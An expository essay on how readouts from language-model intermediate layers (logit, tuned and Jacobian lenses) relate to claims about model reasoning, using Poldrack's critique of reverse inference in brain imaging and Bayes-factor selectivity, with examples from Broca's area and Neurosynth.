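# Reverse inference from layerwise decoding: when intermediate-layer readouts support claims about how a language model reasons

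## How words are read from a model's intermediate layers

A language model predicts the next word of a text through a long series of calculations, and people can't interpret the intermediate numbers just by looking at them. Since 2020, researchers have developed several methods, known as lenses, that convert the numbers at each stage into a ranked list of words. In a typical example, the model receives the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and outputs "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but when Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied a lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appeared in the lists for the middle of the calculation.

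A reader who sees this is likely to conclude that the model reasoned in two steps, first working out which animal the prompt describes and then retrieving its number of legs. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for inspecting models, presents a similar result for the open model Qwen this way. It compares the word "spiders" at the top of the list to the spider a person would think of before counting its legs.

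That conclusion needs justification, because the list is an observation about the model's state at one point, whereas "two steps" describes how the calculation ran. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, acknowledges that a decoded concept might only mirror a decision made elsewhere, like a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it. Judging whether the list supports a claim about the model's reasoning requires knowing exactly what a lens computes.

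### From text to activations

The models discussed here are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, but *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises the vector in turn. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, usually written h.

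Each layer adds something to the vector it receives:

h_next = h + F(h)

Here F is the layer's computation. One part of it, attention, also uses the activations at earlier token positions, but not later ones. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers describe the successive activations at one position as a single channel, called the residual stream.

After the last layer, two further operations turn the activation into a prediction. The first is the final normalization, which rescales the vector. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write a common version of it as norm(z) = Γz / r(z), where r(z) is the root mean square of the vector's entries and Γ is a fixed gain for each entry, set during training. The second operation multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary.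 This gives each token a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

output = softmax(W_U norm(h_final))

Dividing by r(z) and applying the softmax do not change the order of the tokens, because the divisor is positive and the same for every token, and the softmax applies the same increasing function to every score. The gain can change the order, but it is the same for every input. The ranking therefore depends on the dot product of the gain-weighted activation with each token's row of W_U. The model makes this calculation at every token position, so there is a prediction at each point in the prompt, not only at the end.

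### Three lenses

The simplest lens applies the last two operations early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), took activations from the middle of GPT-2, a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and treated them as if they had come from the final layer. This is the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain that the final activation equals h plus the sum of the updates from all later layers, and that the logit lens sets this sum to zero. Its readout, meaning the ranked words or probabilities it gives at one layer and one position, therefore shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

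Such readouts need not make sense. As nostalgebraist observes, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. It would lose no information, but the lens would return gibberish. The method probably works as often as it does because the additive structure of transformers makes it easy for training to keep roughly the same coordinates throughout. In GPT-2, the readouts tended to move from nonsense, through words of the right general kind, to good guesses. After "aut" in "autoregressive", for example, the lens showed "oreceptor" at earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" only later. But nostalgebraist also warned that activations probably hold information that scores over tokens cannot reveal.

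Belrose and colleagues put a correction between the activation and the unembedding. Their tuned lens has an affine map for each layer, which multiplies the activation by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

The constant makes up for what later layers contribute on average, and the matrix makes up for changes in coordinates between one layer and the last. The model itself stays frozen while training adjusts A and b to minimize the average of

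KL(final output ‖ tuned lens(h))

over a body of text. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The target is the model's own final output, whether or not that output is correct. A tuned-lens readout is therefore the best guess at the model's final output that a map of this kind can make from the activation. If "eight" leads the readout at some middle layer, then something in that layer predicts "eight". The layer need not have computed a number of legs, because any cue that reliably goes together with the answer would do.

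The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues starts from cause and effect. Suppose one nudges the activation at position t by a tiny amount and lets the model run on. The final-layer activations will shift slightly at position t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes these shifts, with each entry giving the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of h. For each layer, the lens uses the average of this matrix:

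J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over one thousand prompts resembling training text, because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes a general disposition to output a word with how the word is used in that prompt. The readout gives the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

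J is averaged over a thousand other texts, so in the spider case the readout shows what an activation like this one generally promotes and leaves open what the later layers did with it on this prompt. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how strongly each position influences each later one and found that a small minority of pairs dominates the average. Many of those pairs join a position to itself or to a close neighbour, and the rest involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Much of what the lens measures therefore concerns the next few tokens.

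The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both insert a matrix before the unembedding, but the two matrices capture different relationships. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) explains the difference using the concept of basketball. A fitted map, such as a regression, predicts the likely final state of a model whose activation now contains "basketball", so it picks up whatever usually follows from that concept. A Jacobian gives the words that would become more likely if the activation contained slightly more "basketball" and nothing else changed.

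This contrast is less absolute than it sounds. Yan and colleagues compare J with the slope of the best linear prediction of y from h, where y is the average of the final-layer states at present and later positions. If activations followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the two would be exactly equal:

J = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Real activations are not Gaussian, and the later layers are not linear. In Qwen3-8B, both sources of error shrank as the layer being read approached the last one. The derivation also treats y as a function of h alone, although attention brings in activations from other positions that tend to vary with h. The Jacobian lens is a causal measure by construction, but how much its readouts differ from those of a purely predictive method therefore depends on the model and the layer.

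The choice of lens can change how a model's calculation appears to unfold. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies two lenses to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens, the lower displayed layers show continuations such as "been" and "not", "spider" and "legs" become visible only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. Under the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" overtake it at layer 25. The model would therefore seem to arrive at the spider several layers later under the logit lens than under the Jacobian lens.

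### A model with three words

The differences are easy to check by hand in a toy model with two layers and a vocabulary of three words, "spider", "legs" and "eight". Each activation has three entries, one for each word in that order. The unembedding matrix is the identity and all gains are one, so each entry is its word's score. At the end of the spider prompt, the activation after layer 1 is (3, 2, 0). Layer 2 adds (−2, −2, 4), so the final activation is (1, 0, 4) and the model outputs "eight".

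All three lenses now take the activation after layer 1 as input. The logit lens leaves it as it is.

Suppose layer 2 makes the same update throughout the training text. Training the tuned lens can then set A to the identity and b to (−2, −2, 4), which reproduces the final output exactly and brings the KL divergence to zero.

For the Jacobian lens, suppose that adding one unit to the "spider" entry raises the present and later scores, on average over many prompts, by 0.5 for "spider", 0.5 for "legs" and 0.2 for "eight". Adding one unit to the "legs" entry raises them by 0.5 for "legs" and 0.1 for "eight". Multiplying (3, 2, 0) by these effects gives 1.5 for "spider", 2.5 for "legs" and 0.8 for "eight". Normalization and softmax then produce the following probabilities.

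| Lens | Vector before normalization | "spider" | "legs" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (3, 2, 0) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Tuned lens | (1, 0, 4) | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Jacobian lens | (1.5, 2.5, 0.8) | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The lenses give three different top words for the same activation, and none is a mistake. The model would output "spider" if it stopped after layer 1, its final output will be "eight", and across many texts, an activation like this one mostly promotes "legs". Real lenses also introduce distortions that the toy model leaves out.

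### Content claims, process claims and signatures

Researchers draw two kinds of conclusions from readouts. A content claim is that an activation contains certain information, for example that the middle layers carry information about spiders. A process claim is that the model reached its output by a certain type of computation, for example that it first identified the animal and then used the result to look up the number of legs.

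Even a claim about content requires some inference beyond the readout. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives, through errors in the method or in how people interpret it. A lens can also rank only single tokens. In an example from Gong and colleagues, the prompt describes an object whose gravity traps light, and the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth but has no entry for "black hole". The same token would appear for "black coffee", so the reader has to infer "black hole" from the context.

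A process claim requires much more evidence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that tokens decoded with the logit lens are at most information recoverable from the activation, and that the model may never use it. Showing that the model uses the information would not be enough either, because a process claim is also about how the pieces fit together. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model binds those concepts together. Nanda similarly distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from techniques that find its algorithms, and places the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group.

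The toy model's readouts fit two explanations of why layer 2 added (−2, −2, 4). Layer 2 may have derived "eight" from the "spider" and "legs" entries, which would be two-step reasoning. Or training may have linked the phrases "legs" and "spins webs" directly to "eight", so that layer 2 fetched the answer from earlier positions and would have added the same numbers whatever the "spider" entry was. The activations on this prompt are identical in both cases, so the logit lens and the tuned lens give the same readouts. The Jacobian lens would also give the same list if both versions of the model had the same average derivatives over the lens's thousand prompts. Changing the "spider" entry during a run would distinguish the two, because it would affect what layer 2 adds only in the first case. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude, the answer changed from "8" to "6".

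Most process claims rest on a signature, a pattern of readouts across layers or positions that researchers take as the mark of a process. They treat an intermediate result that peaks before the answer as a signature of step-by-step inference. They treat a wrong answer that ranks first in early layers, before the right one overtakes it, as a signature of a first intuition and a later correction. Researchers have made such inferences since the lenses were introduced. After seeing GPT-2's guesses improve gradually, nostalgebraist suggested, explicitly as speculation, that the model converts its inputs almost at once into predicted outputs and then refines these guesses in light of one another. The improving guesses are the signature of this proposed refinement, but a table of top-ranked words shows only the guesses and not the process that produced them.

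## Reverse inference in brain imaging and the selectivity requirement

Neuroscientists were inferring mental processes from patterns of brain activity well before anyone built lenses to read the intermediate layers of language models. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks local brain activity through changes in blood oxygenation while a person performs a task. Researchers ordinarily use it to find which regions respond when a task requires a certain mental process. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) examined the opposite practice, reverse inference, which means concluding from a region's activity that a certain mental process took place. He found it in nearly every imaging paper, including his own, usually as an explanation for activity that nobody had predicted.

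### The logical form

Poldrack wrote the argument out in three steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Area Z was active while people did task A.
2. In earlier studies, area Z was active when people were supposedly using process X.
3. Therefore, people use process X when they do task A.

One of his examples concerns reward. In a 2004 study, volunteers in a scanner played an economic game in which they could punish players who had cheated. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was active when the volunteers punished effectively, and the researchers inferred that punishing was rewarding. In *Pup Suckling Is More Rewarding than Cocaine*, Ferris and colleagues (2005) reasoned the same way about rats. They found more activity in the striatum of mothers suckling pups than in mothers given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

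The argument has the form "if X, then Z; Z; therefore X", which logicians call affirming the consequent. It is invalid because Z can have other causes. Even if reward always activates the striatum, the striatum might also be active without any reward, for example during movement, which it helps to control.

Poldrack notes that the argument would be valid if area Z were active if and only if process X took place. The deduction requires just the "only if" half, which rules out activity without the process. Earlier studies of the kind cited in step 2 mostly support the other half, that the process produces the activity, so more of them cannot make the argument valid.

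Few neuroscientists think any region meets the condition. In 2011 Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to *The New York Times* about an opinion article that had inferred love for iPhones from activity in the insular cortex. They objected that a brain region rarely maps one-to-one onto a mental state. They added that, in studies of decision making, insular activity accompanies negative emotions more often than positive ones.

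### The Bayesian version

Clouds make rain more likely but not certain. In an example from Poldrack, it rains on 20% of days, the sky is cloudy on 30%, and it never rains without clouds. Out of 100 days, 30 are cloudy and 20 of those are rainy, so seeing clouds raises the probability of rain from 0.20 to 20/30, or about 0.67.

Brain activity can count as evidence in the same way. Let X be the process, Z the activity and T the task. The prior, P(X | T), is the probability that the process takes place in this task, judged before anyone looks at the scan. The activity can then come about in two ways, with the process or without it:

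P(Z and X | T) = P(Z | X) P(X | T)

P(Z and not X | T) = P(Z | not X) P(not X | T)

Here P(Z | X) is the hit rate, meaning how often the region is active when the process occurs, and P(Z | not X) is the false-alarm rate, meaning how often it is active when the process does not occur. The two products add up to the total probability of seeing the activity. The probability of the process given the activity, or posterior, is the share of that total that comes from the first product:

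P(X | Z, T) = P(Z | X) P(X | T) / [P(Z | X) P(X | T) + P(Z | not X) P(not X | T)]

This is Bayes' theorem. Poldrack leaves T out of his formula for simplicity, but he stresses that the prior always depends on the task. A reading task, unlike a finger-tapping task, makes language processing likely before the scan begins. The formula also assumes that the task affects the activity only through whether X occurs. This assumption fails if one of the tasks without X involves some other process that uses the same region.

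Dividing the posterior for X by the posterior for "not X" cancels the denominator and leaves a simpler relationship between odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p):

posterior odds = [P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)] × prior odds

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery (1995) explain in *Bayes Factors* that the data multiply the prior odds by this factor, whatever those odds were, so it isolates what the observation contributes. In the weather example, clouds appear on every rainy day and on 10 of the 80 dry days, so the factor is 1/0.125, or 8. When the observation is a signature, such as a pattern in lens readouts, this ratio is its signature selectivity.

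The valid form of the argument is the limiting case in which the false-alarm rate is zero, so the posterior is 1 for any prior above zero. At the opposite extreme, a region that is active in every task has a perfect hit rate, but its Bayes factor is 1, so its activity provides no evidence.

### Broca's area

Poldrack tested the approach on a reverse inference that many readers would accept, from activity in Broca's area to language processing. Broca's area is in the left frontal lobe and has long been associated with speech. He used BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. Each comparison contrasts brain activity under different conditions, and BrainMap labels it by the kind of mental function studied. Poldrack centred a cube 20 mm wide on a point in Broca's area that an earlier experiment had linked to processing both the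 sounds and the meanings of words. He then counted how many comparisons of each kind had found activity inside the cube.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

The hit rate is 166/869, or 0.19, and the false-alarm rate is 199/2,353, or 0.085. Their ratio gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, so activity in Broca's area is a little over twice as likely in a language comparison as in a non-language one. But the database holds many more non-language comparisons, so they account for more than half of the activations in the cube.

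If the prior probability of language processing is 0.5, activity in the region raises the odds from 1 to 2.3 and the probability to 0.69. Poldrack points out, however, that researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task does not directly manipulate the process, and then the prior is lower. With a prior of 0.1, 100 of every 1,000 tasks would involve language processing. About 19 of those would activate the region, and so would about 76 of the other 900, so the probability of language processing given activation is 19/95, or 0.20.

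A third possible prior is the share of language comparisons in the database, 869/3,222 or 0.27, which gives a posterior of 166/365, about 0.45. This posterior would be right for a comparison drawn at random from BrainMap. But the share depends on what researchers chose to study and which studies BrainMap includes, so there is no special reason to use it as the prior for a new experiment.

The Bayes factor is low even after allowing for sampling error. If the comparisons were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.9 to 2.7. Several comparisons often come from one paper, which widens the interval, but it would have to be much wider to change the conclusion. The absence of activity is even less informative. It occurs in 81% of language comparisons and 92% of the others, so it lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47.

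Part of the explanation is that Broca's area has other functions. *Fronto-thalamic networks and the left ventral thalamic nuclei play a key role*, a study of language loss after strokes, lists action processing, working memory and music. These functions matter because the false-alarm rate is an average over a reference class, the set of cases without the process. Poldrack's reference class was everything in BrainMap without the language label, including studies of perception and emotion. A researcher who wants to know whether a task involves language or working memory needs the false-alarm rate for working-memory tasks. If that rate were 0.15 (an invented figure), the Bayes factor would be 1.3 instead of 2.3.

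The word "selectivity" refers to different quantities in different sources. Poldrack defines it as the hit rate divided by the overall rate of activity, which for Broca's area is 0.19/0.11, or 1.7. Unlike the Bayes factor, this ratio changes with the proportion of language studies in the database, even if the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

### Region size and the Jeffreys scale

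Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes around the same point. The posteriors below follow from his Bayes factors.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.1 | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

He concluded that smaller regions are more selective. A large cube takes in neighbouring tissue with other functions, which adds false alarms. The part of the brain that researchers often equate with Broca's area has roughly the volume of a 28 mm cube, so a claim about "activity in Broca's area" would fall near the bottom of the table. However, fewer comparisons have activity inside a smaller cube, so the estimate of 4.5 rests on less data than the estimate of 2.3.

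Poldrack judged the size of these Bayes factors by a convention that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. Only the smallest cube has a factor above 3. The cut-offs come from equal steps on a logarithmic scale. *bfactor_interpret*, the documentation of a statistical software function, gives them as half-units of the base-10 logarithm, which puts the boundaries at 1, 3.2, 10, 32 and 100. Kass and Raftery's scale, which Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* lists alongside later versions of Jeffreys's, has boundaries at 3, 20 and 150, so a factor of 12 is "strong" on Jeffreys's scale but only "positive" on theirs. A factor of 2.3 is in the lowest category on both.

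These labels describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the conclusion is true. A Bayes factor of 10 raises a prior of 0.1 only to 0.53. Raising the same prior to 0.95 would require a Bayes factor of 171.

### Strengthening the inference

The formula allows two ways to make a reverse inference more convincing, and Poldrack discusses both. The first is to raise selectivity. An experimenter cannot change what a region responds to, but can estimate its selectivity and choose a smaller region. Poldrack also suggests looking at networks of regions, since a combination of regions may be specific to a process even if no single region is.

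The other way is to raise the prior, by choosing a task that is likely to involve the process or by collecting separate evidence that it does. This makes the conclusion more probable without making the brain activity more informative. With a prior of 0.9, activity in the 20 mm cube gives a posterior of 0.95, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

Poldrack's example of separate evidence comes from research on moral judgment. In a 2001 study, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people who were considering "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, and "impersonal" ones. They inferred from differences in brain activity that the personal dilemmas engaged emotion more. They also found that people took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and interpreted the delay as a sign that those people had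 to overcome an emotional response. Poldrack thought this behavioural result strengthened the reverse inference, to the extent that their interpretation of the delay was plausible.

He also warned that behavioural data face the same problem. A slow response, like an active region, can have several causes, and its value as evidence depends on how often it occurs without the process in question. The moral-judgment case later proved to be an example. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) recount in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that a reanalysis of the individual dilemmas found that a handful of them had produced the effect. Fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the harm in those dilemmas, and the predicted pattern disappeared once those dilemmas were removed. Greene (2009) accepted in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that the effect was an artifact. Some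 of the personal dilemmas offered no good reason for the harm, so people rejected it quickly, which made approval look slow by comparison.

Greene maintained that newer evidence supported the underlying theory. In one experiment, a distracting second task slowed people down when they approved of harming one person to save more, but not when they disapproved. This is a better kind of evidence than the original delay because the experimenters interfered with the supposed process instead of inferring it from response times. Quinlan and Cohen consider the later evidence mixed, and cite a study of more than 1,400 people in which neither distraction nor time pressure changed how often participants approved. That study doesn't settle whether distraction slows approval, because the earlier distraction experiment had also found no change in how often people approved.

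### Labels and missing studies

The Broca's area figures depend on the quality of the BrainMap database, and Poldrack's main reservation was that its categories are too coarse. BrainMap divides language into orthography, phonology, semantics, speech and syntax, whereas psychologists make claims about much more specific processes. He thought that powerful reverse inference would not be possible until researchers agreed on a detailed catalogue of mental processes, comparable to the one geneticists have built for gene functions.

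The labels also describe what an experiment was about, which may not match what the participants were doing mentally. People trying to remember a list of digits may silently repeat them, which uses language even if the database lists the experiment under memory. Such cases would be counted as false alarms when they are really hits, so the true Bayes factor would be higher than 2.3.

Selection could push the estimate the other way. If language researchers look for activity in Broca's area and report it when they find it, while other researchers pass over it, the published record will overstate the difference between language studies and other studies. Poldrack raised the possible bias in database entries as a question for future research but did not measure it, and the table does not show which error is larger. Later projects replaced hand-labelled counts with automated decoding across thousands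 of studies, but they too depend on which studies exist and how those studies are described.

### Hypotheses and forward inference

Poldrack did not want researchers to abandon reverse inference. Two years earlier, in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, Poldrack and Wagner (2004) had recommended it for settling a dispute over whether silently repeating words helps people remember them even without thinking about their meaning. Many studies had linked the rear part of the left inferior prefrontal cortex, close to the point Poldrack later used for Broca's area, to processing the sounds of words. Activity there during rote repetition predicted which words people would remember, so Poldrack and Wagner inferred that processing sounds helps to form memories. They acknowledged that the inference would be logically valid only under an "if and only if" condition that few researchers would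 defend. They thought reverse inference worked best as a source of hypotheses for further experiments and worst as an after-the-fact explanation of a single result, and Poldrack reached much the same conclusion in the 2006 article.

In *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, published alongside Poldrack's article, Henson (2006) proposed a way to test competing theories that does not require strong selectivity. The researcher finds two conditions that involve different processes according to one theory but not according to its rival, then checks whether they produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity. Any regions can differ, as long as each process uses the same regions in every condition of the experiment.

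Henson's example was recognition memory. Participants saw words they had studied earlier and reported whether they remembered studying each word or merely knew it was familiar. In one theory, the two reports reflect stronger and weaker versions of a single kind of memory, and in another they draw on two different kinds. The posterior cingulate was more active for "remember" and a right frontal region more active for "know", which seemed to support the second theory. Henson and colleagues then ran a second experiment, in which people rated their confidence that each word was old or new. The right frontal region was most active when confidence was low, for old and new words alike, which suggested that it had to do with checking a doubtful decision rather than with a second kind of memory. The patterns still differed qualitatively, so more than one process was at work, but the difference alone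 could not identify those processes, and naming the one behind the frontal activity would again have taken a reverse inference.

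## Defences of reverse inference and their conditions

Poldrack's figures for Broca's area compared language studies with every other kind of study in a large database. Several researchers have replied that this comparison is too demanding. Researchers can strengthen a reverse inference by narrowing the set of tasks, testing against a specific rival explanation or using a richer measure of brain activity, but each of these helps only under conditions that imaging studies often don't meet.

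### Staying within one task

In a paper published in 2014, Florian Hutzler argued that researchers should judge a region's selectivity within the task at hand. Someone who studies reading has no need to know how often a region responds to pain or finger tapping. The relevant figures are how often the region is active in readers who are using process X, and how often in readers who are not:

Bayes factor within task T = P(Z | X, T) / P(Z | not X, T)

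This version also removes an assumption from the usual formula, that the task affects the activity only through whether X occurs.

Narrowing the comparison to one kind of task can strengthen or weaken an inference. Suppose that, across all tasks, a region is active in 60% of cases with X and 20% of cases without it, which gives a Bayes factor of 3. If, in reading tasks, the region is still active in 60% of cases with X but in only 5% of cases without it, the factor rises to 12. If reading instead requires a kind of attention that activates the region in half of the cases without X, the factor falls to 1.2.

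Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis when the paper first appeared online, and regretted that the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" had spread through peer reviews. But he objected that researchers rarely have data from the same or a very similar task, and mostly use reverse inference when they do not know what to expect. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, later allowed that claims limited to one kind of task may be feasible. In their example, a certain pattern of activity during a reading task might imply that the person is decoding the spelling of words.

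Even with plenty of data from the right task, the method works only if the process sometimes occurs in that task and sometimes doesn't. If every reader uses the process, the prior is already 1 and the scan adds nothing. If only some do, researchers need a way to identify them without relying on the scan.

The philosopher Colin Klein gives the same idea a deductive form in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*. If a brain region performs a function throughout some context, and a new task belongs to that context, then the region performs that function in the new task. The argument is valid, so the inference depends on whether the new task belongs to the context. Strictly, the context is the network of brain regions at work, and the experimenter's description of the task is only a rough guide to it.

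Researchers can disagree about how to categorize tasks even when they agree about the data. One group found that the fusiform face area responded more to faces than to houses, and concluded that the brain has a specialized module for faces. Another group examined the same contrast but assumed that recognizing faces and recognizing houses involve the same process, so they took the difference as information about how that process works. Klein suggests testing such assumptions by checking whether supposedly similar tasks engage similar networks. In a study he cites, Lenartowicz and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the brain patterns of several proposed components of mental control. It could tell most of them apart but did significantly worse with task switching, which may therefore not be a distinct process. A researcher who follows Hutzler has to defend the choice of task category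 as well as the inference within it.

### Comparing named rivals

The philosopher Edouard Machery, also in 2014, defended reverse inference by changing its conclusion. Instead of asking how probable process X is, the researcher asks whether the activity is more likely under X or under a particular rival, Y. The answer is a likelihood ratio:

P(Z | X) / P(Z | Y)

This approach, known as likelihoodism, requires no prior. It also avoids a less visible difficulty with the Bayes factor for X against "not X". If the possible rivals are mutually exclusive and cover every case without X, the false-alarm rate is a weighted average over them:

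P(Z | not X) = sum over rivals of P(Z | rival) × P(rival | not X)

The weights are priors. Poldrack's calculation set them by the number of studies of each kind that happened to be in the database. Machery's ratio has no such weights, so it does not change when researchers publish more studies of emotion or fewer of memory.

The cost is that favouring X over Y may leave X improbable. In the following invented example, exactly one of three processes takes place.

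| Process | Prior | Probability of activity | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| W | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.900 |

A researcher who considers only X and Y correctly finds that the activity favours X over Y by a factor of 3. But the activity lowers the probability of X from 0.10 to 0.075, because W explains the activity better than X or Y does.

For this reason, Gandenberger (2016), in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, rejects likelihood ratios as a complete guide to what to believe or do. Adding priors does not fully solve the problem, because a posterior also covers only the hypotheses someone has thought of. In remarks reproduced in Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*, the statistician George Barnard imagines concluding that one penny has a one-third chance of being unbiased, then reaching the same figure for another penny after considering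 a different set of alternatives. He sees no reason to treat the two results alike. Machery's defence therefore works best when there are independent grounds for thinking that one of the named processes must have occurred.

### Choosing an experiment that separates the rivals

Once researchers have named two rival theories, they can look for an experiment where the theories predict different results. In Henson's forward inference, they look for a qualitative difference in brain activity between two conditions, which a two-process theory predicts and a one-process theory does not.

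Henson counts a difference between two conditions as qualitative only if there is a significant interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the condition differs between regions. Finding that different regions pass the threshold of statistical significance in the two conditions is not enough, because a region that misses the threshold may still be active. He also requires that activity in both regions change in the same direction from a baseline in at least one of the conditions, because a single process that excites one region and suppresses another could also produce an interaction.

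Suppose two regions both have a baseline activity of 0. Their activity rises to 3 and 1 in the first condition, and to 1 and 3 in the second. A single process that steadily raised activity in both regions as it grew stronger could not produce this result, because activity is lower in one region and higher in the other in the second condition than in the first.

*Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* (2015) points out an asymmetry in forward inference. Many different results could support the two-process theory, whereas support for the one-process theory has to come from finding no difference. Both theories may also be wrong. Henson accepts that someone can always invent a third explanation afterwards, but he asks for one specific enough to test. He thinks the common complaint that one condition was "more difficult" has little force unless someone can vary difficulty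 while holding the process of interest constant.

Henson did not think forward inference could replace reverse inference. Researchers need reverse inference to link processes across different theories, and even to decide whether a second experiment has reproduced the pattern found in the first.

### Neurosynth and large-scale decoding

All of these approaches except forward inference require estimates of how often an activity pattern accompanies different processes. Neurosynth, which Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*, automatically derives such estimates from published papers. It extracted 100,953 locations of brain activity from the tables of 3,489 studies. It treated a study as being about pain, for instance, if "pain" made up at least one in every thousand words of the text.

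For each term and each voxel (a small volume of brain), Neurosynth sorts the studies into a two-by-two table by whether they use the term and whether they report activity within 10 mm of the voxel. The table gives the probability of activity given the term, and Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the term given activity. Yarkoni and colleagues set every term's prior to 50% because the terms' actual frequencies differ so much that using them would have made the results hard to compare.

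The two probabilities were often highest in different regions. Studies of working memory most consistently reported activity in areas including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but activity in the anterior prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex was more specific to working memory. Some frontal regions were active in many studies of pain and emotion but in an even larger share of other studies, so activity there made it less likely that a study involved pain or emotion.

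Yarkoni and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category, to combine evidence from the whole brain. They tested it on scans of 281 people who had performed a working-memory task, looked at unpleasant photographs or felt painful heat. The reported accuracies imply the following Bayes factors.

| Classifier's verdict | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bayes factor |
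|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.94 | 0.20 | 4.7 |
| Emotion | 0.70 | 0.14 | 5.0 |
| Pain | 0.65 | 0.02 | 33 |

The classifier missed about a third of the pain scans, but the label "pain" was by far the strongest evidence because it was so rarely wrong. Whole-brain patterns can therefore be much more selective than activity in Broca's area, as Poldrack had hoped when he suggested looking beyond single regions. But the false-alarm rate for pain was measured only on working memory and emotion scans. In a wider test with 25 terms, the classifier could not distinguish "executive" from "working memory" better than chance, probably because researchers use the two terms for similar studies.

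### Is the anterior cingulate selective for pain?

A dispute over Neurosynth's results began in 2015, when Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger published a paper claiming that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is selective for pain. Many kinds of task activate the dACC, which lies near the midline of the brain. Lieberman and Eisenberger compared pain with three other accounts of the region's function (executive processing, conflict and salience) and concluded that pain described it best. Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, rejected the claim in a series of blog posts. Tor Wager, a co-author of the original Neurosynth paper, published a critical reply with several colleagues.

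The argument was partly about statistics. Lieberman and Eisenberger relied on z-scores, which measure how surprising an association would be if the term and the activity were unrelated. A high z-score makes it likely that some association exists but does not give its size. Yarkoni insisted in *Still not selective* that a claim about what activity implies is a claim about probability and so requires a prior.

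About 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth used the term "pain". With that prior, the probability of pain given activity was at most 10% in most of the dACC. A rise from 3.5% to 10% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 3.1. The same factor gives very different probabilities with other priors.

| Prior for pain | Posterior given activity |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 3.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 96% |

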